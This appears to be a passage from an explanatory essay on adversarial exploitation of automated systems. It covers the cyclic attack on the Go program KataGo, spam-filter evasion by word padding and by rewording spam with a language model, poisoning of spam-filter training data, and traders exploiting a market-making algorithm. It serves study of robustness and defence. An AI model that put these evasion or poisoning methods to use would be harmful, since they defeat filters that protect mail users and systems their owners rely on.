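Amateurs learned to beat superhuman Go programs by copying a trick that another program had found. People had played against KataGo, a free and extremely strong Go program, for about three years, but nobody is known to have used the trick on it. In late 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo. A strong player on their team studied that program's games and was soon beating top Go programs himself. KataGo's developer has since blocked several versions of the trick, but new versions still worked in 2024.

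### The rules and the trick

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Players call a group dead if it can't escape capture, and they usually leave it in place instead of using moves to capture it. The game ends when both players pass. Each player then counts their stones and the empty points they surround, and the higher total wins.

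KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. The search plays out the most promising moves and applies the network to the positions that follow. KataGo gets stronger as it searches more positions before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo is superhuman when it searches more than about 128 positions a move, though some people object to calling a program superhuman if amateurs can beat it.

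The trick is known as the cyclic attack, and it has four steps:

1. The attacker builds a small group in an area that KataGo dominates. The group looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo, which is far ahead on points, plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties and captures it.

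The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo searched 1,600 positions a move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker started the inner group on move 20 and began to surround the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, using moves that a person who had played for only a few months might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture.

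### How a program found it

The attacker in that game was an adversarial policy, a program trained only to beat one particular opponent. Wang and colleagues started it from a random network, partly so that it would explore odd strategies instead of becoming another strong Go player. It trained against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions, and could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

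The first version of the paper, from November 2022, reported a different exploit. The adversary scattered stones through KataGo's territory and waited for KataGo to pass. A person would treat those stones as dead, but under the computer rules in use, they kept the surrounding territory from counting for KataGo. The adversary could then pass and win. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, but stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions a move.

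Wang and colleagues blocked the exploit with a rule against passing early, then trained another adversary against the patched KataGo. This adversary found the cyclic attack, which they published in January 2023. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. When KataGo searched 10 million, which can take a good home computer over an hour a move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

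The adversary plays Go badly. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that Tony Wang, a team member and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked at about beginner level. A novice can therefore beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The cyclic attack fits the narrow definition of an exploit very well, since the adversary wins without being good at Go.

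Training the adversary that found the attack took the equivalent of 2,223 days, or about six years, on one V100, a graphics chip common in AI research. That was roughly 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary began to rely mainly on rings about halfway through its training, and it struggled against KataGo with search until the last tenth or so.

### Why players had missed it

KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have practised against it and used it to analyse their games. They had plenty of chances to find weaknesses, and the Go community knew of several. Go programs often misread ladders, in which one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board, and they misplayed some complicated openings. KataGo's creator, David Wu, fixed these by hand, adding a special module for ladders and extra training positions for the openings.

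It is less clear whether anyone had noticed the problem with rings. Wang and colleagues include it in a list of known weaknesses that draws largely on discussions with Wu, but they had not heard of it before the adversary found it, and they write that nobody knew a player could exploit it consistently. Somebody may well have seen a program misjudge a ring before 2022, but there is no record of anyone turning this into a way to win.

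One likely reason is that large rings almost never come up in normal play. People who want to win don't usually build a group that looks dead and then concede much of the board around it. In the waiting-time formula, r was high because so many people were playing, but p was close to zero for the kind of game they played, so even a million more such games might not have exposed the weakness.

Wang and colleagues also tested four simple, odd strategies, including playing random moves and mirroring the opponent's moves. None worked well once KataGo searched even four positions a move. Easy exploits tend to turn up when a program practises against itself, so training removes them, but the cyclic attack needed a long sequence of moves that looked bad until the end.

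### How people copied it

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then used it without a computer's help. On KGS, a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest bot available there. He also captured the ring in the other game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine then gave the same bot a head start of three, five and then nine stones, and won each time. A professional with a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to any human or program. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

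Pelrine seems to have carried the attack over to other programs more easily than the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero, while the adversary won 8 of 132. This comparison overstates his advantage, because Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 positions a move against the adversary and 4,096 in those games against Pelrine. But he understood the plan and could adjust it, whereas the adversary chose its moves by predicting what KataGo would do, so it repeatedly mispredicted Leela Zero's moves.

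Nobody has published how many hours Pelrine needed. Human wins are absent from the paper's January 2023 version but appear in the next one, from February. This suggests that he learned the attack within weeks, although he may have started earlier, since he was analysing the adversary's games for the team. He was already an expert player. A person using the attack doesn't have to outplay KataGo, but still needs skill to surround a large group without leaving a gap.

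The attack soon spread beyond the team. According to Wang and colleagues, other people used it to beat the strong programs KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Players online also came up with new arrangements of the ring, and Wu collected some of them to train KataGo. Nobody seems to have counted how many people learned the attack or how often they won with it, so how fast it spread is known only roughly.

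Finding the exploit took longer than learning it. Three years of public play had produced no known cyclic exploit, and a program needed the equivalent of six years of computing on one chip to find it. People then learned it from game records, probably within weeks, since the record of one win contained most of what a good player needed to know.

### Repairs and new attacks

*Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that led the work, dates the disclosure of the cyclic attack to December 2022. On 15 December, Wu wrote that he had already spent several hours adding ring positions to KataGo's training by hand. From then on, about one practice game in 1,250 started from such a position. The share later rose to a few in a thousand as players sent in more examples.

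KataGo's defence against the original adversary improved over months. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched just 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, increasing its total training compute by about half, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move. It still attacked a ring of stones, but in a slightly different place.

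Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of making a Go program safe from such attacks:

- **Training on chosen positions.** This was Wu's method, and they tested KataGo versions from December 2023 and May 2024.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against the adversary, trained the adversary to beat the result, and went through this cycle nine times.
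- **A different kind of network.** They built a new program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer.

They then trained new adversaries against each program. The last column of the table gives the total computing used to produce each adversary, including the earlier versions it built on, as a share of the total used to produce the program. Most of these shares come from the longer 2024 version of the paper by Tseng and colleagues.

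| Program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attack won | Adversary's computing as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
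| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Attacking the vision transformer looks like it takes a lot of computing compared with training it, but only because Tseng and colleagues trained it so little. Most of the computing used to train its adversary had gone into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack to the vision transformer took 409 chip-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer itself.

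The small percentages in the other rows also need care, because they include KataGo's years of ordinary training. Over the nine rounds, the extra training for defence took 282 chip-days and the training for attack took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Blocking an attack that has already been found therefore takes much less computing than finding the next one. But each repair covered only the versions of the attack that had come up in training. After nine rounds, the program usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds but lost to new ones.

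The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. No attack on the repaired versions did as well at high search settings as the original attack had in 2022.

### The gift attack

The gift attack was the only one in the table that didn't use a ring. It depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a spot where it would normally take one back immediately. But the adversary has arranged the board so that taking the stone back would repeat an earlier position, so KataGo can't, and a group of the adversary's that had looked dead survives. KataGo's training included the superko rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule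 forbids.

People have not managed to copy this attack in any useful way. Pelrine found it fairly easy to make KataGo give the stones away, and he won with the attack when KataGo used no real search. He failed in several attempts when it searched 256 and 512 positions a move. Tseng and colleagues think this is because the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to detect what happens next. The adversary can strike that balance more precisely than a person can.

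Pelrine had more success with the new cyclic attacks. He needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of them against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which searched 512 positions a move. He copied the larger-ring attack on his third attempt, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions. The vision transformer was the easiest to beat, even when it searched 65,536. How fast people can copy a machine's exploit thus depends on whether it is a plan they can follow or requires fine adjustments they can't make.

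### How long the repairs have taken

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and one of the new cyclic attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's success rate had fallen from 91% to zero when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, and the cyclic attack's had fallen from 65% to 3% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues then spent about 290 chip-days training the larger-ring adversary from an older adversary, and it beat the May version of KataGo in most games.

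KataGo's repair time depends on what counts as the exploit. Stopping a particular adversary took about three to five months, but cyclic attacks in general still worked 17 months after Wu learned of them. Libratus, by contrast, could add responses to new bet sizes overnight.

The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, so these results don't show how well KataGo resists cyclic attacks in 2026.

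### Why the programs misjudge rings

According to Wu, the network determines whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring-shaped group, the information returns to where it started, and the network can't detect that it is a repeat. The network then counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. When Wang and colleagues broke the ring in a position by changing a stone or two, KataGo's assessment changed dramatically, even though the state of the game was almost the same. They found the clearest differences in a few parts of one late layer of the network, and training on ring positions changed those same parts. The ring itself evidently causes the errors, but that doesn't explain why the network never learned to evaluate rings correctly.

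Wu suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. The vision transformer tested this directly and failed in the same way. It also misjudged a ring on a small 11-by-11 board, where distance should matter less. It estimated White's chance of winning at 80% in a position that Black was winning, and at 2% after a single change broke the ring. Convolution can't be the whole cause, although Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might do better.

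The type of network may still affect how vulnerable a Go program is to these attacks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of the original adversary's games, the mixed network reduced the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo also did well against old attacks before it lost to new ones.

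In theory, a program that learns by self-play, practising against itself, can approach an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. In practice, its only opponent has the same blind spots and never tries to build a ring. With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues see self-play as a likely remaining cause. Their experiment can't test this, since the vision transformer also learned by self-play.

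The comparison by Ju and colleagues partly tests whether self-play causes the weakness. Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, yet the attack still had a 70% chance of success against the convolutional one, so the weakness does not require self-play. Rings are very rare in both human games and self-play, which makes a shortage of examples a better explanation than self-play itself.

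But a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the losses either. By May 2024 KataGo had trained on ring positions for well over a year, and the program that went through nine rounds had encountered many rings. Both still lost to rings with a slightly different shape or different stones inside. To a person these are all the same problem, and the same defence works every time, which is to capture the group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. The networks seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning that general rule. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a more varied set of opponents, as AlphaStar did, or using methods like those behind the best poker programs.

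Amateurs could win partly because the programs' search was limited. A program that searched far enough ahead would find the capture, however badly its network judged the ring. Wang and colleagues examined ten board positions in which KataGo had made the losing move after searching 1,600 positions. When they let it search 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

During training, the adversary learned to set traps that took longer to close against opponents that searched more. The average number of moves between KataGo's fatal mistake and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions a move and let it search a billion. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. Limited search helps explain why KataGo doesn't catch its network's mistake in time, but no realistic amount of extra search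 would fix the problem.

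## How fast do spammers adapt to filters?

Spammers have adapted to new filtering techniques within a week, and mail providers can retrain a filter in about an hour. Both move much faster than their counterparts did with KataGo, whose developer needed months to stop a single adversary. Some tricks nearly vanish once filters detect them and others remain common for years afterwards, but filters still stop most spam.

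### How a filter scores words

A simple filter learns from examples how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose "free" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages, and "pills" in 10% and 0.5%. The word "free" then multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 10, and "pills" multiplies them by 20. If the odds start at 1 to 1, a message with both words has odds of 200 to 1, and the filter blocks it. This method is known as naive Bayes, and the naive part is that it treats each word as separate evidence:

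odds of spam = starting odds × the product, over all words, of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate).

The sender can lower the odds to 20 to 1 by dropping or disguising "free", or can instead add words that are common in legitimate mail. If "meeting", "attached" and "regards" are each eight times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, adding all three divides the original odds by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. The odds fall to 0.39 to 1, so the message gets through while still advertising free pills.

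### An experiment on getting past a filter

*Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) tested how people learn to evade a filter without knowing its weights. The study recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person did one or two tasks, 482 in total. In each task, they saw one of ten spam or phishing messages (phishing mail tricks people into giving away sensitive information) and had 20 chances to submit an edited version.

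The filter used naive Bayes with 500 words and was about 91% accurate on ordinary mail. After each submission, people learned whether their message had got through. If it had, they received a score, which was higher if they had changed the original less. Their best score determined their pay, from $1 to $5. Real spammers also have to get past the filter without changing the message too much, since a message that no longer sells anything is useless to them.

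In randomly chosen tasks, the filter reversed 10% of its decisions. It stopped 77% of submissions without this noise and 82% with it. With noise, average scores fell from 26.9 to 20.3 on a scale from 10 to 100.

The five-point gap understates how much the noise hurt people. Most submissions deserved to fail, so random reversals let through more messages than they stop. If people had written the same messages as before, the filter would have stopped fewer of them:

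0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72, or 72%.

The noisy filter, which reversed 10% of its decisions, stopped 82% of messages. If the 82% counts decisions after reversal, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.82, where q is the share it would have stopped without the reversals. On that reading, q is 90%, so only 10% of the messages from people facing this filter would have passed without the reversals, compared with 23% of everyone else's.

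People got better at passing both filters over the 20 submissions, but they learned faster on the one without noise, and the gap widened. The scores of messages that got through improved little, so people weren't learning to pass with fewer changes.

Noise may also have discouraged people. They made about 46 edits per submission with noise, compared with 48 without it. People generally spent more time on their next attempt after their score improved, and less after several failures in a row.

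Noise also made word swaps less useful. In about half the tasks, people could replace a word with a synonym or a similar spelling without penalty. This raised scores by 25% without noise but by only 3% with it, when people made fewer such swaps. People rarely used synonyms in either case. Synonyms made up less than 3% of all edits, while changes of a letter or two made up over 45%.

### How false answers slow learning

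Ke and colleagues also estimated how different factors affected the odds that the noisy filter would stop a submission. The table converts their results into multipliers, each with the other factors held constant.

| Change | Effect on the odds of being stopped |
|---|---|
| One more submission of experience | × 0.68 |
| The filter reversed its answer to the previous submission | × 22 |
| One more reversed answer at any earlier point | × 1.46 |
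| The filter tracks ten percentage points more of the original's words | × 2.2 |

The first multiplier is e^−0.39, because the model adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds. A submission with an 82% chance of being stopped has odds of about 4.6 to 1. One more try of experience cuts the odds to 3.1 to 1, or a 76% chance of being stopped. A false answer on the previous try raises them to about 100 to 1, or a 99% chance.

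A false answer probably does so much damage because it is usually a false success. If 90% of submissions deserved to fail, about nine in ten reversals led people to think a bad message had worked, and they would naturally submit something similar next. The lasting damage is smaller, because each past reversal cancels almost exactly one try's worth of learning (0.68 × 1.46 ≈ 0.99).

These multipliers are only a rough guide. If each of nineteen further tries multiplied the odds of being stopped by 0.68, those odds would fall by a factor of more than 1,500, and the filter would stop almost nothing by the end of a session. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 82%.

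The experiment is good evidence that inaccurate feedback slows people down, but a mail provider couldn't copy it directly. Reversing 10% of decisions at random would block one legitimate message in ten and deliver 100,000 copies of a spam message sent a million times. Ke and colleagues accept that noise makes a filter less accurate and recommend adding only a small amount.

A spammer can also average out the noise by submitting each test message three times and taking the majority result, which will be wrong only 2.8% of the time if the reversals are independent. This takes about three times as many attempts, which is a lot for a person with 20 tries but not for a spammer with a stock of free email accounts. A provider can't easily hide its filter's decisions from spammers who have accounts, because they can check which messages reach the inbox. Spammers targeting Hotmail, then Microsoft's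 email service, opened accounts there and sent themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter, and only then sent spam in bulk.

The last row of the table suggests that tracking more words could be a defence without these drawbacks. People did worse on messages in which the filter tracked a larger share of the words. Engineers usually try to keep the number of tracked words small because this tends to make a filter more accurate on new mail, but here it left more of the message free to change. The comparison covered only ten messages, though, so something else about the harder ones may also have mattered.

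### Tricks that died out and tricks that persisted

Microsoft trained its first spam filters on mail from 20 users and then did not update them for many months. This worked until filters became common enough for spammers to care about them. By 2007, more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers a day were each labelling a message as spam or legitimate. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. Some techniques worked well when Microsoft tested them on years of old mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of their introduction at Hotmail.

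Spammers' tricks lasted longer when there were more ways to do them. In 2003, 5% of spam sent to Hotmail disguised letters by writing them in code that displayed as ordinary text. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 its share had fallen to zero. Another trick, breaking up words with invisible markers, had many variants, some hard to detect. It rose from 7% of spam to 15% over the same period.

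Pu and Webb made the first large count of spammers' tricks in 2006, using the rules in SpamAssassin, a free spam filter. Each rule checks for one sign of spam, such as a subject line in capitals. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, summarises Pu and Webb's results and repeats the count on 169,274 spam messages collected over about five years.

| Pattern over the period | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
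|---|---|---|
| Died out | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Mixed or highly variable | 39% | 18% |

The agreement on the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own definitions of the three patterns and used a different version of SpamAssassin. Their method also counts a trick as extinct if it was very rare from the start.

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, studied the filter's effect more directly by running six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. New rules generally matched less and less spam after their release. The January 2007 version detected more than 65% of the spam from 2006, the most of any version, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Its developers had built it from spam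 they had already seen, so it worked best on spam sent just before its release.

They also compared how common individual tricks were before and after SpamAssassin had a rule for them:

| Trick | Year of rule | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty imitation of an Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
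| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Greeting from a computer with a temporary internet address | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

The greeting in the last row is how a computer identifies itself when it delivers mail. Five of the ten tricks that Calais Guerra and colleagues list as persisting involve this greeting, and none of their ten examples of extinct tricks do. A spammer can correct a date in the software that writes the messages, but the greeting probably persisted because it came from the machines that spammers were using, many of them hijacked home computers. Nick Feamster of Georgia Tech argued in 2006 that filters should rely more on such properties of the network, because spammers could change their wording more easily than anyone could build a new filter.

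Even blocking network addresses did not stop spammers for long if they could replace the addresses cheaply. Providers typically updated their lists of blocked addresses every hour, so some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. Samosseiko and Thomas (2006) describe a website address that was registered at 1:28 one morning and appeared in spam by 1:30, too soon for any list of known bad addresses to include it.

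These records show that tricks declined after filters detected them, but they do not always show that the filters caused the decline. Tricks that hid words in a message's formatting code became less common from the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's rules against them came out in June 2004. Other filters may have detected them earlier, or spammers may have used them less for another reason.

Spammers also adapted at very different speeds. About a fifth of spam in 2010 was of a kind that SpamAssassin's 2002 version often caught. Almost half was of another kind, which the 2007 and 2009 versions caught about 99% of the time. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were using old software or still believed that old tricks worked. Sending a message costs so little that a trick can remain profitable even if it gets messages into only a few poorly protected inboxes.

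This mixture may explain why Sullivan, in a 2004 study that Calais Guerra and colleagues cite, called rapid change in spam a myth. Sullivan analyzed 2,500 spam messages and found two main components of the variation among them. One stayed constant over time and accounted for 70% of the variation, while the other changed and accounted for 16%. Most spam can look much the same from year to year even if the most skilled spammers change their methods every week.

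Filters kept up even though spammers adapted quickly. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor and Fingal, 2007) reported that Google's filters caught the vast majority of spam and rarely blocked legitimate mail. Spammers need volume to make money, but a trick they use millions of times soon gives the provider plenty of examples to train on. Libratus had a similar advantage over its poker opponents, since it first repaired its strategy against the bets they used most.

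### Filters that anticipate the spammer

Filters are always retrained after spammers have changed their messages. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to anticipate those changes by treating filtering as a game. The spammer receives a gain for each message that gets through and a penalty for each change. For each blocked message, the spammer finds the changes with the smallest total penalty that would get it past an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and makes them if that penalty is less than the gain.

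When a message would pass, the anticipating filter then adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into exactly this one. In the pills example, the spammer needs to add three innocent words, since two would leave the odds at 3.1 to 1. Removing any one of the three would get the message blocked, which is a sign that it was disguised.

Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary filter with one that anticipates the spammer's changes, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer made any changes, and all 481 once the spammer could add about 20 words to each. The anticipating filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the anticipating filter missed 164 spam messages and the ordinary filter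 missed 408.

These results depend on the spammer behaving exactly as the filter is designed for. The simulated spammer doesn't know that the filter checks for disguised spam, so it never adds more innocent words than it needs. A real spammer could add five when three would be enough. The message would then still look legitimate with any one of them removed, so the filter would not detect the disguise.

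The model also leaves out the time spammers need to learn how a filter works, because it assumes they know every word's weight from the start. The people in the experiment by Ke and colleagues had to learn by trial and error, and most of their attempts failed. Dalvi and colleagues left several problems for later work, including incomplete information, adversaries who play badly and long-running contests.

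A simple simulation of a repeated contest between a spammer and a filter never settled down. The spammer added innocent words, the filter learned that they now appeared in spam, and the spammer dropped them. The words then became rare in spam and looked innocent again, so the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

Real spam has also alternated between tactics, though less regularly. Wang, Irani and Pu examined 5.1 million spam messages in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* and found that the share containing web pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009 and dipped in 2006 and 2008. In 2010, Calais Guerra and colleagues saw signs that spammers were returning to tactics from 2006, which the newest filter detected less well than the one before it. A filter that drops its defenses against old tactics to make room for new ones may therefore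 need to add them back later.

Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the spammer couldn't tamper with the training messages. But Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a learning filter, useless. Frequent retraining shortens repair time, but it also gives attackers more chances to influence what the filter learns.

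### AI-written spam

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote at least 51% of spam in April 2025. Their estimate for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier, was at least 14%. They calibrated their methods on mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when AI wrote almost none of it. AI's share of spam therefore rose from almost nothing to about half in 29 months. The sample contains only malicious mail that Barracuda detected, so the share among messages that got through may be different.

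AI has mostly made existing methods easier to carry out. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used it to improve their writing, not to change their strategy. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), they also appear to use it to test which wordings get past filters. Participants in the 2016 experiment did the same by hand, 20 times per task. In the waiting-time formula, AI raises r, the number of attempts a day.

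Rewording spam with a language model can also help it get past filters, at least those that count words. In one set of tests, up to 73.7% of the reworded spam got past SpamAssassin, at a cost of 0.17 cents a message. Replacing words using a dictionary worked at most 0.4% of the time.

AI-written phishing also seems to be harder for some filters to detect than for others. When researchers at Teesside University tested 63 AI-written phishing emails on three mail services, Gmail and Outlook let more through than Yahoo did, though the test was very small. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector by Nahmias and colleagues that was trained only on older phishing and legitimate mail. It still scored 91% on 333 AI-written phishing emails, using a measure that combines how many it caught with how often its alarms were right.

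Attackers have been slower to use AI to tailor messages to individuals. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 7,700 participants in which AI-personalised messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Generic messages did equally well whether people or AI wrote them. But *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found personalisation in only 8.6% of real targeted phishing emails reported since September 2023, compared with 75–92% of those its own AI system generated. Some of those reports are three years old, so attackers may be personalising more emails now.

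## How fast do traders learn to profit from other traders' algorithms?

A trader may need only a few trades to see how a simple algorithm responds, and can then profit from it for months if its owner doesn't notice. Traders who find such a weakness usually earn more by keeping it secret, so the public record consists largely of court cases and academic papers on price patterns.

### A price that moves by a fixed step

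A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share all day and earns the spread, which is the difference between its two prices. It normally raises both prices after somebody buys from it, because the buyer may know that the share is worth more and because it now has fewer shares to sell. It lowers them after somebody sells to it. Many market makers are programs, and a well-designed one moves its prices further after a large trade than after a small one.

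Suppose a program ignores size. It offers to buy at 100 kroner and sell at 101, and it moves both prices up by half a krone after every purchase and down by half a krone after every sale. A trader can then profit in three steps:

1. Buy 1,000 shares at 101. The program's prices rise to 100.50 and 101.50.
2. Buy 10 more shares five times, at prices that climb from 101.50 to 103.50. The program now offers to buy at 103.
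3. Sell 1,000 shares back at 103 and the remaining 50 at 102.50.

The first 1,000 shares earn 2 kroner each, or 2,000 kroner before fees. The other 50 cost 5,125 kroner and sell for exactly that. If the step is s, the spread is S and the trader makes k small purchases, the profit on each share in the first block is

(k + 1)s − S.

In this example, one small purchase is enough for the trader to break even on the block, and each further purchase adds half a krone of profit per share. If the program instead moved its prices by half a krone per 1,000 shares traded, the trader would lose about 550 kroner on the same orders.

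### Larsen and Veiby against Timber Hill

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, found a program with this weakness on the Oslo stock exchange. It belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), the men did not know each other. While watching orders and trades, each saw that the prices of certain shares moved automatically, however many shares had changed hands and even if a buyer had taken only part of what was on offer, and guessed that he was dealing with a program. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age.

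Both men used the three steps above and sometimes reversed them, starting with a large sale that pushed the price down. They traded three stocks that few other people traded, and usually finished within minutes, before anyone else's orders could disturb the price. They occasionally lost money.

| | Veiby | Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in the charges | 42 | 30 |
| Period | 21 November 2007 to 31 March 2008 | 9 January to 14 March 2008 |
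| Gain before fees | 243,000 kroner | 156,442 kroner |

The average gain was about 5,500 kroner an episode, or roughly $1,000 at the time.

Nobody recorded when either man first traded against the program, so the time each took to find its weakness is unknown. Larsen's remark suggests that he found it quickly once he started paying attention. The first episodes in the two men's charges are only seven weeks apart, which also suggests that the weakness was easy to find.

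The trick doesn't seem to have spread much. *Robotsaken*, a set of seminar slides on the case (Falkenberg Kjøde, 2010), reports that the exchange examined well over 100 unusual episodes and that only three of its member firms took part in all of them. Those three firms usually accounted for 80–90% of the trading. A member firm can have many customers, so these figures don't rule out a few imitators.

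### Why Timber Hill kept losing

The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms as early as December 2007, within six weeks of the first episode Veiby was charged over. The exchange assigned an investigator in February and briefly halted trading in one of the shares on 14 March. The last episode Veiby was charged over came on 31 March, more than four months after the first. Timber Hill eventually stopped its program from changing prices after every trade regardless of size, but the judgment doesn't give a date.

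Timber Hill, the market maker, did not repair its program quickly, even though every successful exploit cost it money. Judge Tønder, who dissented from the acquittal, explained that a person trading this way would soon have noticed the steady losses and stopped, whereas the program kept trading until somebody responsible for it checked. The losses were also small, at about 400,000 kroner over 72 episodes, and may not have stood out in the accounts of a firm that specialised in automated trading. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, pointed out that a firm might even knowingly tolerate such losses if a better program would cost more. Nothing in the judgment indicates that Timber Hill had made this calculation.

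Larsen blamed his own impatience for their discovery. In a Financial Times interview that AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* reprints, he said the problems arose when he was "bored in Florida" and placed some larger trades. This can't be the whole explanation, because the alarms began before the first of the episodes he was charged over. But smaller trades would plausibly have kept the exploit going longer.

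### Conviction and acquittal

Oslo's district court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days, and confiscated 270,000 kroner in total. An appeals court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades fit the wording of the ban on manipulation, because the men had created artificial prices. But the majority decided, with some doubt, that the law wasn't meant to punish what they did. The men had traded openly, given no false information, and traded on too small a scale to do the market much harm, and expert witnesses said that traders generally accepted such tactics. The majority also counted the end of Timber Hill's irrational pricing as a benefit to the market.

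The two dissenting judges thought the men had distorted prices purely to profit from them, and could have reported the weakness to the regulator instead. They also doubted that only Timber Hill had suffered. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

The law affects how quickly traders exploit algorithms because it affects how many are willing to try. The district court had warned that such trading might grow if the courts allowed it. In *Robotsaken*, the prosecutor's slides on the case, Knudsen (2012) asked whether traders were now free to manipulate a market if their counterparty was a robot, and answered that it would depend on the facts of each case. Larsen, at least, was not deterred, and told the Financial Times that he had recently bought shares cheaply from a UBS algorithm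 that lacked a lower price limit.

### How published patterns fade

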